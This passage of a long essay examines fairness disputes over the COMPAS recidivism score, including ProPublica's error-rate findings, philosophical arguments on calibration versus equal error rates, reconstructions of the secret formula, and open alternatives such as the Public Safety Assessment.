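Even so, calibration can conflict with a process criterion, such as the rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor then has to use the room. Hedden would give up the rule before giving up calibration. Someone who ranks them the other way would still understand the predictor correctly, since everyone can see that it uses the room.

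### Whether defendants are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden in *People are not coins* that risk scores for people differ morally from estimates of a coin's bias, because the scores come from the records of other, similar people. One could measure a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but nobody can release a defendant a thousand times. They argue that judging someone by other people's behaviour may violate a right to be treated as an individual. If it does, fairness may also constrain how the harm of wrong predictions is distributed, for example by requiring equal error rates.

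They compare Hedden's argument to the discovery of a healthy red whale, which refutes the claim that every healthy whale is blue. But if there are two kinds of whale, one kind might still have to be blue to be healthy. Similarly, equal error rates could be unnecessary for predictions about coins but necessary for predictions about defendants.

Hedden's second version of the example is harder to answer in this way. In it, any well-calibrated algorithm predicts recidivism for people who have been randomly assigned to two rooms. The algorithm can base its scores on other people's records, as real ones do. Error rates may differ between the rooms, even though the algorithm has not treated anyone worse because of their room.

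Both versions leave out history. Hedden accepts that rooms, unlike races, are not the basis of past oppression and do not affect what people are like, but maintains that a single counterexample shows that a criterion is not necessary for fairness in general. That is true, but critics of COMPAS need only a narrower claim about groups with a history of mistreatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone defend such a claim. They hold that a model is unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without making its predictions for others unreasonably worse. A coin example cannot refute this, because it contains no disadvantaged group. Whether a given model could be improved in this way depends partly on how it works.

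In another reply, Hu denies that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for all of them. For example, COMPAS scores correspond to roughly equal reoffending rates for black and white defendants, but Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found a large difference between the sexes in the Broward data. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Someone who defends COMPAS as calibrated therefore has to say for which groups, and why those groups matter.

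### What a wrongly flagged person can complain about

The coin example shows that unequal error rates can be harmless. Long (2020) makes the stronger claim in *Fairness in machine learning* that a gap in false positive rates is never unfair in itself.

Long imagines a teacher grading papers that deserve either an A or a B in two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 wrongly receive a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in Section 2 (4 of 10).

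Filbert, whose A paper in Section 2 received a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher grades the same way there. If belonging to the other group would have made no difference to him, he has no complaint about how the teacher treats the two groups, and if nobody has such a complaint, the gap is not unfair. Suppose instead that the teacher had been harsher in Section 1 and given 12 Bs there, of which only 75 percent were correct. Three of that section's 20 A papers (15 percent) would then have received a B. Filbert should now prefer Section 2, even though its false positive rate is still much higher.

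Long's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the teacher grades both sections in the same way, which the numbers don't guarantee. The A papers in Section 2 may happen to be closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert's paper would have received a B in either section. Or the teacher may know that Section 2 is weaker and read every paper from it more sceptically. Filbert would then be right to wish he had been in Section 1. Both explanations fit the same table, so the strength of Long's argument in a particular case depends on how the grades were decided.

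Someone with a program's formula can test whether a defendant's race affects his score by keeping his answers fixed, changing his race, and recomputing the score. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the score would stay the same. But a black defendant who wonders how he would have fared as a white man may also imagine that he would have gone to a different school and met the police less often. Those changes could alter his answers and therefore his score.

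In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) takes the first approach. He proposes matching people from the two groups who are alike in everything except group membership, and checking whether both predictive parity and equal error rates hold among them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such matching makes sense for race or sex. For instance, they argue that because men are steered towards mathematics, a program that rewards a mathematics degree is not really blind to sex. One can use the formula to answer either version of the defendant's question, but not to show which version is relevant to fairness.

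Long also tries to explain why equal false positive rates seem so fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but they have only 120 places. They should hold a lottery that gives all 150 the same chance of missing out, and it would be unfair to exclude men at a higher rate. Equal false positive rates look like the same requirement, but a judge does not know which defendants will stay out of trouble. In practice, the judge could equalise the rates only by using different cutoffs for black and white defendants, which would mean detaining some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk.

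The criterion also has odd implications when a high score brings a benefit. If the county paid money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so some of them would receive nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Long concludes that the criterion gives a plausible result in Broward only by coincidence, because the group with the higher base rate there is also the disadvantaged one. A defender of the criterion could reply that it was meant only for burdens such as jail. That reply is coherent, but it makes the complaint about unequal rates depend on what happens to people labeled high risk.

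### One threshold for everyone

Long and Corbett-Davies and Goel would look at the cutoff that turns scores into decisions. Suppose that detaining a person has a cost c, and that preventing a crime has a value b. Detaining someone who would reoffend with probability r costs c for certain and prevents a crime with probability r. It is worthwhile when

r × b > c, or r > c/b.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, judges should detain people who are more than 50 percent likely to commit a crime if released. If the good and the harm are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too. A lower threshold for one race would mean detaining some of its members while releasing equally risky people of the other race.

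A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates between groups, because the rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A group with more members just above the threshold will have more false positives, even if the judge treats every borderline case the same way. The coin rooms differ for the same reason.

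Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that calibration is not enough to ensure fairness. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants could rate everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the ratings are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away reliable minority applicants who live in poor areas. An investigator could not detect this from the repayment records, but could see from the model that it ignored income and from the bank's files that the bank had that information. Calibration therefore needs to be supplemented by a process criterion, such as a duty to use the relevant information one has.

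By the same reasoning, a fair program may sometimes need to use group membership. A score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women in Broward County will reoffend, and a judge who relied on it would detain some women while releasing men who were more dangerous.

The threshold rule also leaves a moral choice open, since someone has to choose c and b. Long thinks that detention may well do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which would justify a higher threshold for them, and Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for this too. The argument for different thresholds would then rest on the harm mistakes do, not on unequal error rates. How much harm detention does is an empirical question, and how to weigh that harm against crime is a question of value, so examining a risk model's weights won't settle either.

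Long also thinks biased policing probably makes arrest data overstate black defendants' risk of reoffending, and would correct the scores for it. The correction would help black defendants, as equalizing false positive rates would, but its size would depend on how biased the arrests are, not on the gap in error rates.

### How the costs of mistakes are shared

The arguments so far favour Northpointe's position, or something close to it. Hellman (2020), however, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the company's measure addresses the wrong question, because it is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about how to act.

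She illustrates the difference with a baby who had been in a house with a bat. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies but recommended the injections anyway, since untreated rabies is fatal. In another example, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages.

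Predictive parity lets a judge be equally confident in a high score whoever receives it. Hellman doubts that its absence is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Before deciding whether the exam is unfair to men, one would want to know which way its mistakes go. If men mostly get better grades than they deserve, they have little to complain about compared with women.

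She proposes using the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate instead. An airport accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one. Each balance reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. If that judgment differed by race, the system would, in her words, "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". In the Broward data, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants (44.8 ÷ 28.0) and about half the false negative rate for white defendants (23.5 ÷ 47.7).

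Hellman concedes that this comparison can mislead. Because of infra-marginality, a county could weigh mistakes identically for both races and still produce different ratios. She therefore treats a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The gap is a reason to spend money on checking whether the arrest data are biased, and to ask whether the score *compounds injustice*, meaning that it uses the effects of an earlier wrong to justify a further harm. Suppose people who left school early reoffend more often, and black defendants left early because their schools were worse. A score that counts schooling may be accurate, but it harms these defendants again because their schools were bad.

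This example combines all three kinds of dispute. The formula would show how much schooling adds to a score. The history of the schools would show whether the defendants suffered an injustice. A person could accept both sets of facts and still think a court may use any accurate information about risk.

The coin example doesn't refute Hellman. The ratios there are 3 and 1, a difference that on her view calls for an inquiry, and the inquiry would find random coins and an honest predictor. Hedden accepts that a failed criterion can be evidence of unfairness. They seem to differ mainly over what to do if an inquiry finds that the data are accurate but reflect past injustice. Hedden would say that the unfairness may lie in society or in how the scores are used, and that the remedy may belong there too, such as criminal justice reform or different thresholds. Hellman thinks the injustice also gives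 officials a reason to hesitate before using the data at all.

### Changing what the score leads to

The choice between the two measures looks unavoidable partly because both concern a single decision. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this approach formal fairness, which judges people by one standard, according to their characteristics at the moment of decision. A college that admits everyone by the same grades and test scores is fair in this sense, even if black applicants attended far worse schools. Green prefers substantive fairness, which draws on theories of equality that aim to end the subordination of some social groups by others. It also considers how the groups came to differ and what happens to the people the decision goes against.

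This leads to two kinds of reform. The first reduces the inequalities that produce different base rates. If those rates moved closer together, the mathematical conflict would shrink. The second reduces the harm done by an unfavourable decision. If a high score in Broward led to an offer of help instead of jail, a false positive would mean offering help to someone who didn't need it. The theorems would still hold and the error rates would still differ, but the difference would matter much less.

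Green's proposal is the only one here that could make both sides of the 2016 dispute better off. But it takes time, and judges who still detain some people must decide whom to detain in the meantime. It also isn't neutral, because someone who thinks that a court's job is to judge the case in front of it, and that schools and poverty are matters for legislatures, will reject the wider standard. That disagreement is about how much a fairness criterion should cover.

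Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Many objections would remain. Detaining people for what they might do is controversial even if errors are spread evenly across racial groups, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, so comparing groups cannot resolve them.

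Evidence about a model settles such complaints most easily when people already agree on the criterion. Narayanan describes Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants from videos. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background, the same video received a much higher score. Almost nobody thinks a bookshelf should affect a job application, so once the journalists had shown that it did, there was little left to argue about.

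### What kind of disagreement this is

Hedden and Long treat the dispute as one in which somebody is mistaken. If they are right, it takes moral argument to establish which criterion is correct, and examining how COMPAS works internally would not reveal it. Once the criterion was established, whether COMPAS met it would be a factual question, such as whether its scores are calibrated. Disagreement should also shrink as people work through the arguments, and among specialists it has to some extent. Hedden, Long, Corbett-Davies and Goel, and Hellman disagree about a good deal, but none of them thinks that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. Narayanan observes, however, that the academic debate did little to change how the public saw the disparities that ProPublica had reported.

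The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a different way to understand such disputes in his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He argued that people disagree endlessly about the proper use of some concepts, such as art and democracy, even though each side has good reasons. Calling something democratic praises it, and people can rank the parts of democracy, such as majority rule and equal participation, differently without misunderstanding the word.

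In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to fairness in computer systems. They think the COMPAS debate was so bitter partly because people were unclear about how they were assessing fairness. If they are right, clearer terms would resolve some of the dispute, including confusion such as that over ProPublica's 45 percent figure. More information about the model would give both sides new evidence to argue from, but it wouldn't force either to change its position. For example, if the formula were public and put heavy weight on unemployment, one person would see that as proof of bias and another as proof that the program used relevant facts.

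The difficulty with Gallie's account is that when a dispute lasts for decades, we can't tell from that alone whether it has no answer or people have been slow to accept the answer. The coin example also seems to have made progress on a question that looked permanently open, by showing that several popular criteria are not requirements of fairness in every case.

A third possibility is that the two sides were answering different questions. The judge's question begins with the score, while the defendant's begins, as Hellman puts it, with reality. If so, both sides can be right, much as Gelman thought in 2016.

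A judge who had the program's formula would still want to know how often people with a given score reoffend, which the formula does not contain. A defendant, however, could use the formula to work out his own score from his answers. He would then learn nothing more from the false positive rate for his race about whether the program would flag him. That rate would still matter to anyone concerned with how the harm from mistakes falls on black defendants as a group, because that concern does not depend on what any one defendant knows.

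Separating the questions doesn't remove the need to choose, because a court cannot both release and detain a defendant. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. On this principle, the choice depends on what justifies detention. If it is the crime that a person would actually go on to commit, then everyone who would commit none should face the same chance of jail, which is close to ProPublica's standard. If it is the risk that the evidence supports, then people with equal risk should face the same chance, which is closer to the single threshold.

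On this view, the statistical dispute depends on an older one about when the state may lock people up to prevent crimes. Philosophers have argued well against the claim that fairness always requires equality on some particular statistical measure. They have made much less progress on when preventive detention is justified, how much past injustice should count, and how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. Gallie's description of essentially contested concepts fits those questions better than it fits the choice between two fairness measures.

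### Choosing a measure without agreement

A county that uses risk scores has to adopt some standard while the argument continues. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), begins by noting that the people who make decisions with algorithms and the people subject to those decisions may disagree about evidence and justice. He turns to *public reason*, an idea John Rawls made central to political philosophy. It requires those who hold power to justify their rules by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or personal morality. An organisation that uses an algorithm would owe the people it scores this kind of justification.

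In Broward, the sheriff would need to give reasons beyond Northpointe's recommendation of predictive parity. He might say that detention protects potential victims and that the county applies one threshold to everyone. A defendant could then question whether arrests are a good measure of crime, whether the threshold is too low, and whether unemployment should count. People need to know what the program takes into account to assess this justification properly, so interpretability would be useful even though it cannot settle which criterion to use.

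The main objection is that a procedure only replaces the dispute over which measure is right with a dispute over who should choose. Public reason rules out some arguments, such as an appeal to the superiority of one race. But a reasonable citizen could propose either "people with the same risk should receive the same treatment" or "innocent people of every race should face the same danger of jail." If public reason allows both principles, someone still has to choose between them.

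Disagreements about fairness can also reappear when people design the procedure for settling them. Aziz Huq, a law professor whose view Hellman discusses, would judge a risk tool by its effects on everyone in a minority group, including people who might become victims of crime. Hellman compares only the people the tool scores. A county setting up a public hearing faces the same choice when it decides whether to include crime victims and neighbours as well as defendants. Narayanan doubts that there is a neutral way to decide how strongly to correct for unfairness, and thinks the decision has to be political.

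The objection is right that a fair procedure does not prove that its result is fair. But people accept many decisions they consider wrong, such as the outcome of an election, because they accept how the decision was made. A defence lawyer could accept that the county had the right to adopt predictive parity and still keep arguing for equal error rates until the county reviews its choice.

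## Re-analyses of the score records: what opening the formula settles

While philosophers argued over which measure was right, other researchers re-examined the Broward County records. ProPublica had published its data and code, so anyone could repeat its calculations. But because Northpointe kept the weights in the COMPAS formula secret, outsiders had to infer what the formula does from its scores.

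### What ProPublica's regression measured

ProPublica said its regression had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, and that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

ProPublica's model, fitted to 6,172 defendants, adds up a number for each characteristic and turns the sum into the probability of a medium or high score. ProPublica estimated that each prior offence adds 0.269 to the sum, being under 25 adds 1.308, and being black adds 0.477. Being black therefore multiplies the estimated odds of a medium or high score by e^0.477, or 1.61, when the other characteristics are the same.

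The figure of 45 percent comes from converting those odds into probabilities for one kind of defendant: a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. Under the model, his chance of a higher score is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is black, which is 45 percent higher. With five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, so the black defendant is only 26 percent more likely to get the higher score.

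COMPAS does not take race as an input, so 0.477 cannot be a weight in its formula. It must reflect a difference between black and white defendants that the regression left out or described badly. ProPublica did not have defendants' answers to the questions about work, schooling and drugs. It also sorted ages into three bands, so the regression treated an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If scores fall steeply with age, and black defendants are younger than white defendants within a band, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

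Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased. But finding out whether age was the problem required working out how the formula uses age.

### Reconstructing the formula from its lower edge

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence formula without its weights:

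raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each built from several items on the questionnaire.

In this formula, only the two ages can lower a score. So among people of a given age, the lowest score should belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who gave the least risky answer to everything else. For that person, the subscales add nothing and age at first arrest equals current age. In a plot of raw score against age, the lower edge of the points therefore shows what age alone contributes. According to the guide's equation, that edge should be a straight line.

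The edge of the scores, plotted against age, was curved. In the general recidivism score, each year of age lowered the edge by 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 points from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 points after that. The violence score fell by 0.205 points a year until about 22 and by only 0.025 points a year after 48, so one year at age 20 counted for about as much as eight years at age 50. Rudin and colleagues fitted each curve to about a hundred people with no known criminal history, after removing a handful whose recorded ages looked wrong.

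Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history, once with race and once without. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 points for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees, a more flexible method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

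Even a weak dependence on race could mean a gap that a defendant might care about. Adding race to the linear model reduced its error by about as much as it would if half the people in the data were black and scored 0.2 points higher than others with the same age and record. A defendant under 33 would have to be nearly four years older to lower his score by 0.2 points. The result limits how large a racial gap can be but doesn't rule one out. If there is a gap, it presumably comes from answers about jobs, schooling or drugs, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 items on those subjects.

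The missing items also affect the age curve. The method assumes that at almost every age someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every subscale, and Rudin and colleagues could check this only for criminal history. If hardly any 18-year-olds can give the least risky answers about work, the lower edge of the scores will be too high at young ages, and a linear relationship with age will look curved. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. They were puzzled that criminal history explained so little of what remained after they removed age, and listed possible reasons, including flawed data, missing questionnaire answers and scores that the software or its users had miscalculated.

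In 2018, Rudin, Wang and Coker also wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, when its table uses three age bands. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), objects only that ProPublica assumed a specific form for age that appears to be incorrect. That objection holds, since three flat steps describe a steep curve poorly, but it doesn't establish how much of the 0.477 comes from age.

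### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the journal that published the 2020 version. They called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" and wrote that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They took it to mean that the formula may well transform age before using it, as they had conjectured. They added that it is odd to call an equation informal, and that a reporter could easily have taken it literally.

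Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues counted arrests instead, they found a somewhat clearer lower edge for criminal history, so part of their puzzle may have come from their own data processing. A third objection was that the models Rudin and colleagues had trained "without age" still included age at first arrest. They answered that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none.

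Because the formula was secret, two teams argued in print over whether a variable enters it linearly, which anyone with the formula could have checked in a minute. Northpointe replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. The people it scores do not have that access. Rudin and colleagues understood that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, but the weights were still secret in 2026.

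The smaller dispute over whether COMPAS uses 137 inputs is easier to resolve, because the two sides were counting different things. The questionnaire has 137 items, up to 26 of which are used in the violence score, and the equation for that score combines five numbers. In its 2018 statement on the risk assessment, equivant counted six inputs.

Even a complete vindication of Rudin and colleagues would leave ProPublica's false positive rates exactly where they were.

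### An error in the follow-up period

The largest factual correction to the dispute did not require knowing the formula. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the number of people in ProPublica's two-year file by COMPAS screening date. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to the start of April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The file still contained 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended.

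ProPublica had kept everyone it could follow for two years, plus anyone who reoffended within two years. It therefore kept people screened late only if they reoffended. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The table gives Barenstein's results by race.

| Measure | Black, ProPublica's file | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica's file | White, corrected |
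|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they concern only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had about the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore leaves its main finding intact. It slightly weakens Northpointe's, since the gap in predictive values grows from four points to six, and fewer than half of the white defendants with a higher-risk label went on to reoffend. The base rates still differ by about 13 points, so the impossibility theorems still apply.

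Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had released the file. Northpointe had used the same file in 2016 without noticing the problem, and so had Flores and colleagues. By 2019 it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues complain that researchers often use such data to demonstrate a method's performance without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

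### Errors in individual scores

Open data helps less when the question is about one person. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after a wrong entry on his COMPAS form produced an incorrect score. He found the error on the form afterwards, but Rudin and colleagues report that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

With an open formula, Rodríguez or his lawyer could have entered the right answer and recalculated the score. That would have settled the dispute over the score, which was purely about the model. It would not have shown whether the board would have released him with the correct score.

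Nobody knows how common such errors are. If staff get 1 percent of answers wrong, about three quarters of 137-item forms will contain a mistake, but only about a quarter will contain one among the 26 items that can affect the violence score. Rudin and colleagues searched the Broward records for people whose scores looked too low. One man with 28 earlier charges, 11 of them for armed robbery, had the lowest possible violence score. Since only the two ages can reduce a score, they argued that such cases should be impossible unless inputs were wrong or missing. Their later recount weakens the argument a little, because 28 charges may come from far fewer arrests. The formula and the man's answers would show which explanation is right.

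Openness makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. Rudin and colleagues also describe a case in California in which a court released a defendant after someone mistyped his criminal history into a very simple scoring system. He was later accused of murder.

### An age rule with no hidden parts

Rudin and colleagues considered the simplest model they could think of, to see what would be left to argue about if the model were completely open. It predicts that anyone aged 24 or under will be arrested within two years and that no one else will.

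The rule never uses race, and a person can check its prediction with a birth certificate. Yet in the Broward data, its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. Both gaps are roughly half as large as those for COMPAS. A rule that uses age and the number of prior offences has gaps about as large as COMPAS does.

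The gap comes from the defendants' ages. The age rule's false positive rate is the share of people aged 24 or under among those who did not reoffend. If that share is 30 percent for black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants, the gap is 10 points. Further research into the model could not explain the gap better or remove it.

People who understand all this can still disagree. Someone who insists on error-rate balance will say that the rule is unfair, since black defendants who don't reoffend are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Someone who thinks age is a legitimate reason to expect reoffending will say that the gap merely reflects a younger population. One could also ask for equal error rates within each age group. The rule passes that test automatically because it treats everyone of the same age alike. Its false positive rate is 100 percent up to the age of 24 and zero above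 it, regardless of race. But as Rudin and colleagues point out, any policy aimed at the young would pass this test, however disproportionately it affected black defendants.

They also use the age rule against ProPublica. By controlling for age and criminal history in its regression, ProPublica seemed to accept that a score depending only on those factors would be fair. The age rule depends only on age, yet it fails ProPublica's other test, equal error rates. ProPublica could reply that it was making two separate complaints, one about how COMPAS treats similar people and another about who is harmed by its mistakes. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must also object to the age rule.

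### Whether transparency should come first

Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts should insist on transparent models before worrying about which fairness measure those models satisfy. They argue that a transparent model is easier to debate than a secret one, and that more people can take part, whatever definition of fairness they prefer. They also consider transparency a form of procedural fairness, because it is unfair to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system and deny people a clear explanation that they can verify.

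Rudin and colleagues argue that courts would lose no accuracy by insisting on this, since simple models predict recidivism as well as complicated ones. As an example, they give a model that an algorithm found in the data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using it, but anyone can read it and identify its flaws.

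Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, agrees that transparency is fundamentally important but doubts that a simple public formula provides enough of it, because in criminal justice "algorithms do not do very much". They inform decisions that people make. The risk of reoffending is only one of several considerations, and no equation describes how a judge or parole board combines them. Even if Rodríguez's score had been right, the board could have given it whatever weight it chose.

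Rudin and colleagues reply that this is a further reason to publish the formula, because a judge who doesn't know what a score already includes can't sensibly add other facts to it. The COMPAS recidivism scores leave out the current charge. One man in the Broward records, charged with kidnapping but with no prior offences, received a score of 1. A judge would badly misread that score by assuming it reflected the kidnapping charge.

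Chouldechova also argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a secret one. The history of COMPAS supports this. ProPublica found the unequal error rates, and Barenstein found the mistake in the follow-up period, by studying what happened to people after they were scored. Rudin and colleagues suspect that ProPublica would never have investigated a formula openly based on age and criminal history. They may be right, but researchers could still have measured such a formula's error rates by comparing its scores with what happened to people afterwards.

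### Arrests as a measure of crime

The outcome records show whom the police arrested, so neither they nor the formula shows how many people committed new crimes. In the corrected data, 43 percent of black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. The same gap would appear if equal shares of both groups committed new offences, and police arrested only offenders but were 1.4 times as likely to arrest a black offender as a white one.

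Some estimates of the real difference are larger. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites criminologists who think police are on average more than twice as likely to arrest a black person as a white person for an offence. It also cites survey data in which black people make up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. On those figures, a black user is nearly three times as likely to be arrested as other users.

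The drug figures may not hold for robbery or assault, where police often act on a victim's report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the disparity extends to violent crime, and they see no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. But they acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, it is just as hard to show that the rates are equal.

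Inspecting a model can reveal where the problem might enter. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The one in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but probably less likely to commit a crime, since the same number of arrests there implies fewer offences. Using the neighbourhood in a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. Someone who can read the formula will see that it uses the neighbourhood, but will need evidence about policing to know how much this distorts the score.

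### The accuracy cost of fairness constraints

A common objection to fairness constraints is that they make predictions less accurate and so lead courts to release more people who will commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that if arrests are a biased measure of crime, predicting arrests less accurately need not mean predicting crime less accurately.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimated that black people receive risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people do. This analysis and the one by Rudin and colleagues compare different people, which probably explains why they seem to contradict each other. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables contains sex, year of birth, marital status and legal status, and has no measure of prior record. Their estimate therefore probably includes differences in criminal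 history that Rudin and colleagues had removed.

They also trained a standard model on the COMPAS scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This is evidence that an ordinary model can exaggerate a disparity in its training data, though they tested their own model, not COMPAS.

To measure the loss from imposing fairness, they trained models under two constraints: *demographic parity*, which requires the model to rate the same share of each group low risk, and equal error rates across groups. They compared the predictions with rearrests in records that incorporate Barenstein's correction. The table adds up their counts for 1,244 people, with a separate unconstrained model as the baseline for each constraint.

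| Model | Rated high risk, not rearrested | Rated low risk, rearrested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for demographic parity | 90 | 231 | 923 (74%) |
| Demographic parity | 3 | 421 | 820 (66%) |
| Baseline for equal error rates | 141 | 151 | 952 (77%) |
| Equal error rates | 39 | 261 | 944 (76%) |

The model with demographic parity achieved equality by rating nearly everyone low risk. It rated only 23 of the 1,244 people high risk and missed 250 of the 262 black defendants whom police rearrested. One could say the result had no drawback only if biased policing accounted for almost all of those arrests. Bias against black defendants also cannot explain the 47 additional misses among everyone else.

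The constraint on error rates supports the paper's title much better. It cut the number of correct predictions by only eight. Among people who were not rearrested, the gap between black defendants and others in the share rated high risk fell from 17 percentage points to 5. The share of rearrested people whom the model missed was still unequal, at 51 percent for black defendants and 72 percent for others.

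Accuracy stayed stable, but the constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who were later rearrested. For each needless detention it avoided, a court that used the model would make roughly one more release that ends in another arrest. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each outcome is and on how many of the 110 arrests were for conduct that police would have overlooked in someone else.

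## Risk tools whose formulas were public

If people objected to COMPAS because its formula was secret, tools with public formulas should not have drawn the same objections. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, made roughly this prediction in *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, arguing that closed software risks a public backlash and that openness is the best way to keep public trust and find and remove flaws. Rudin and colleagues, who also put transparency first, showed with their age-only rule that an open formula can have unequal error rates. No court used that rule, but several governments have tried open or partly open tools on real people.

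### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a free tool for judges who are deciding whether to release someone before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent arrest.

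Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* gives the full formula. The formula uses nine factors, all about the person's age, current charge or court record. The points for the new-arrest score are as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
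| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
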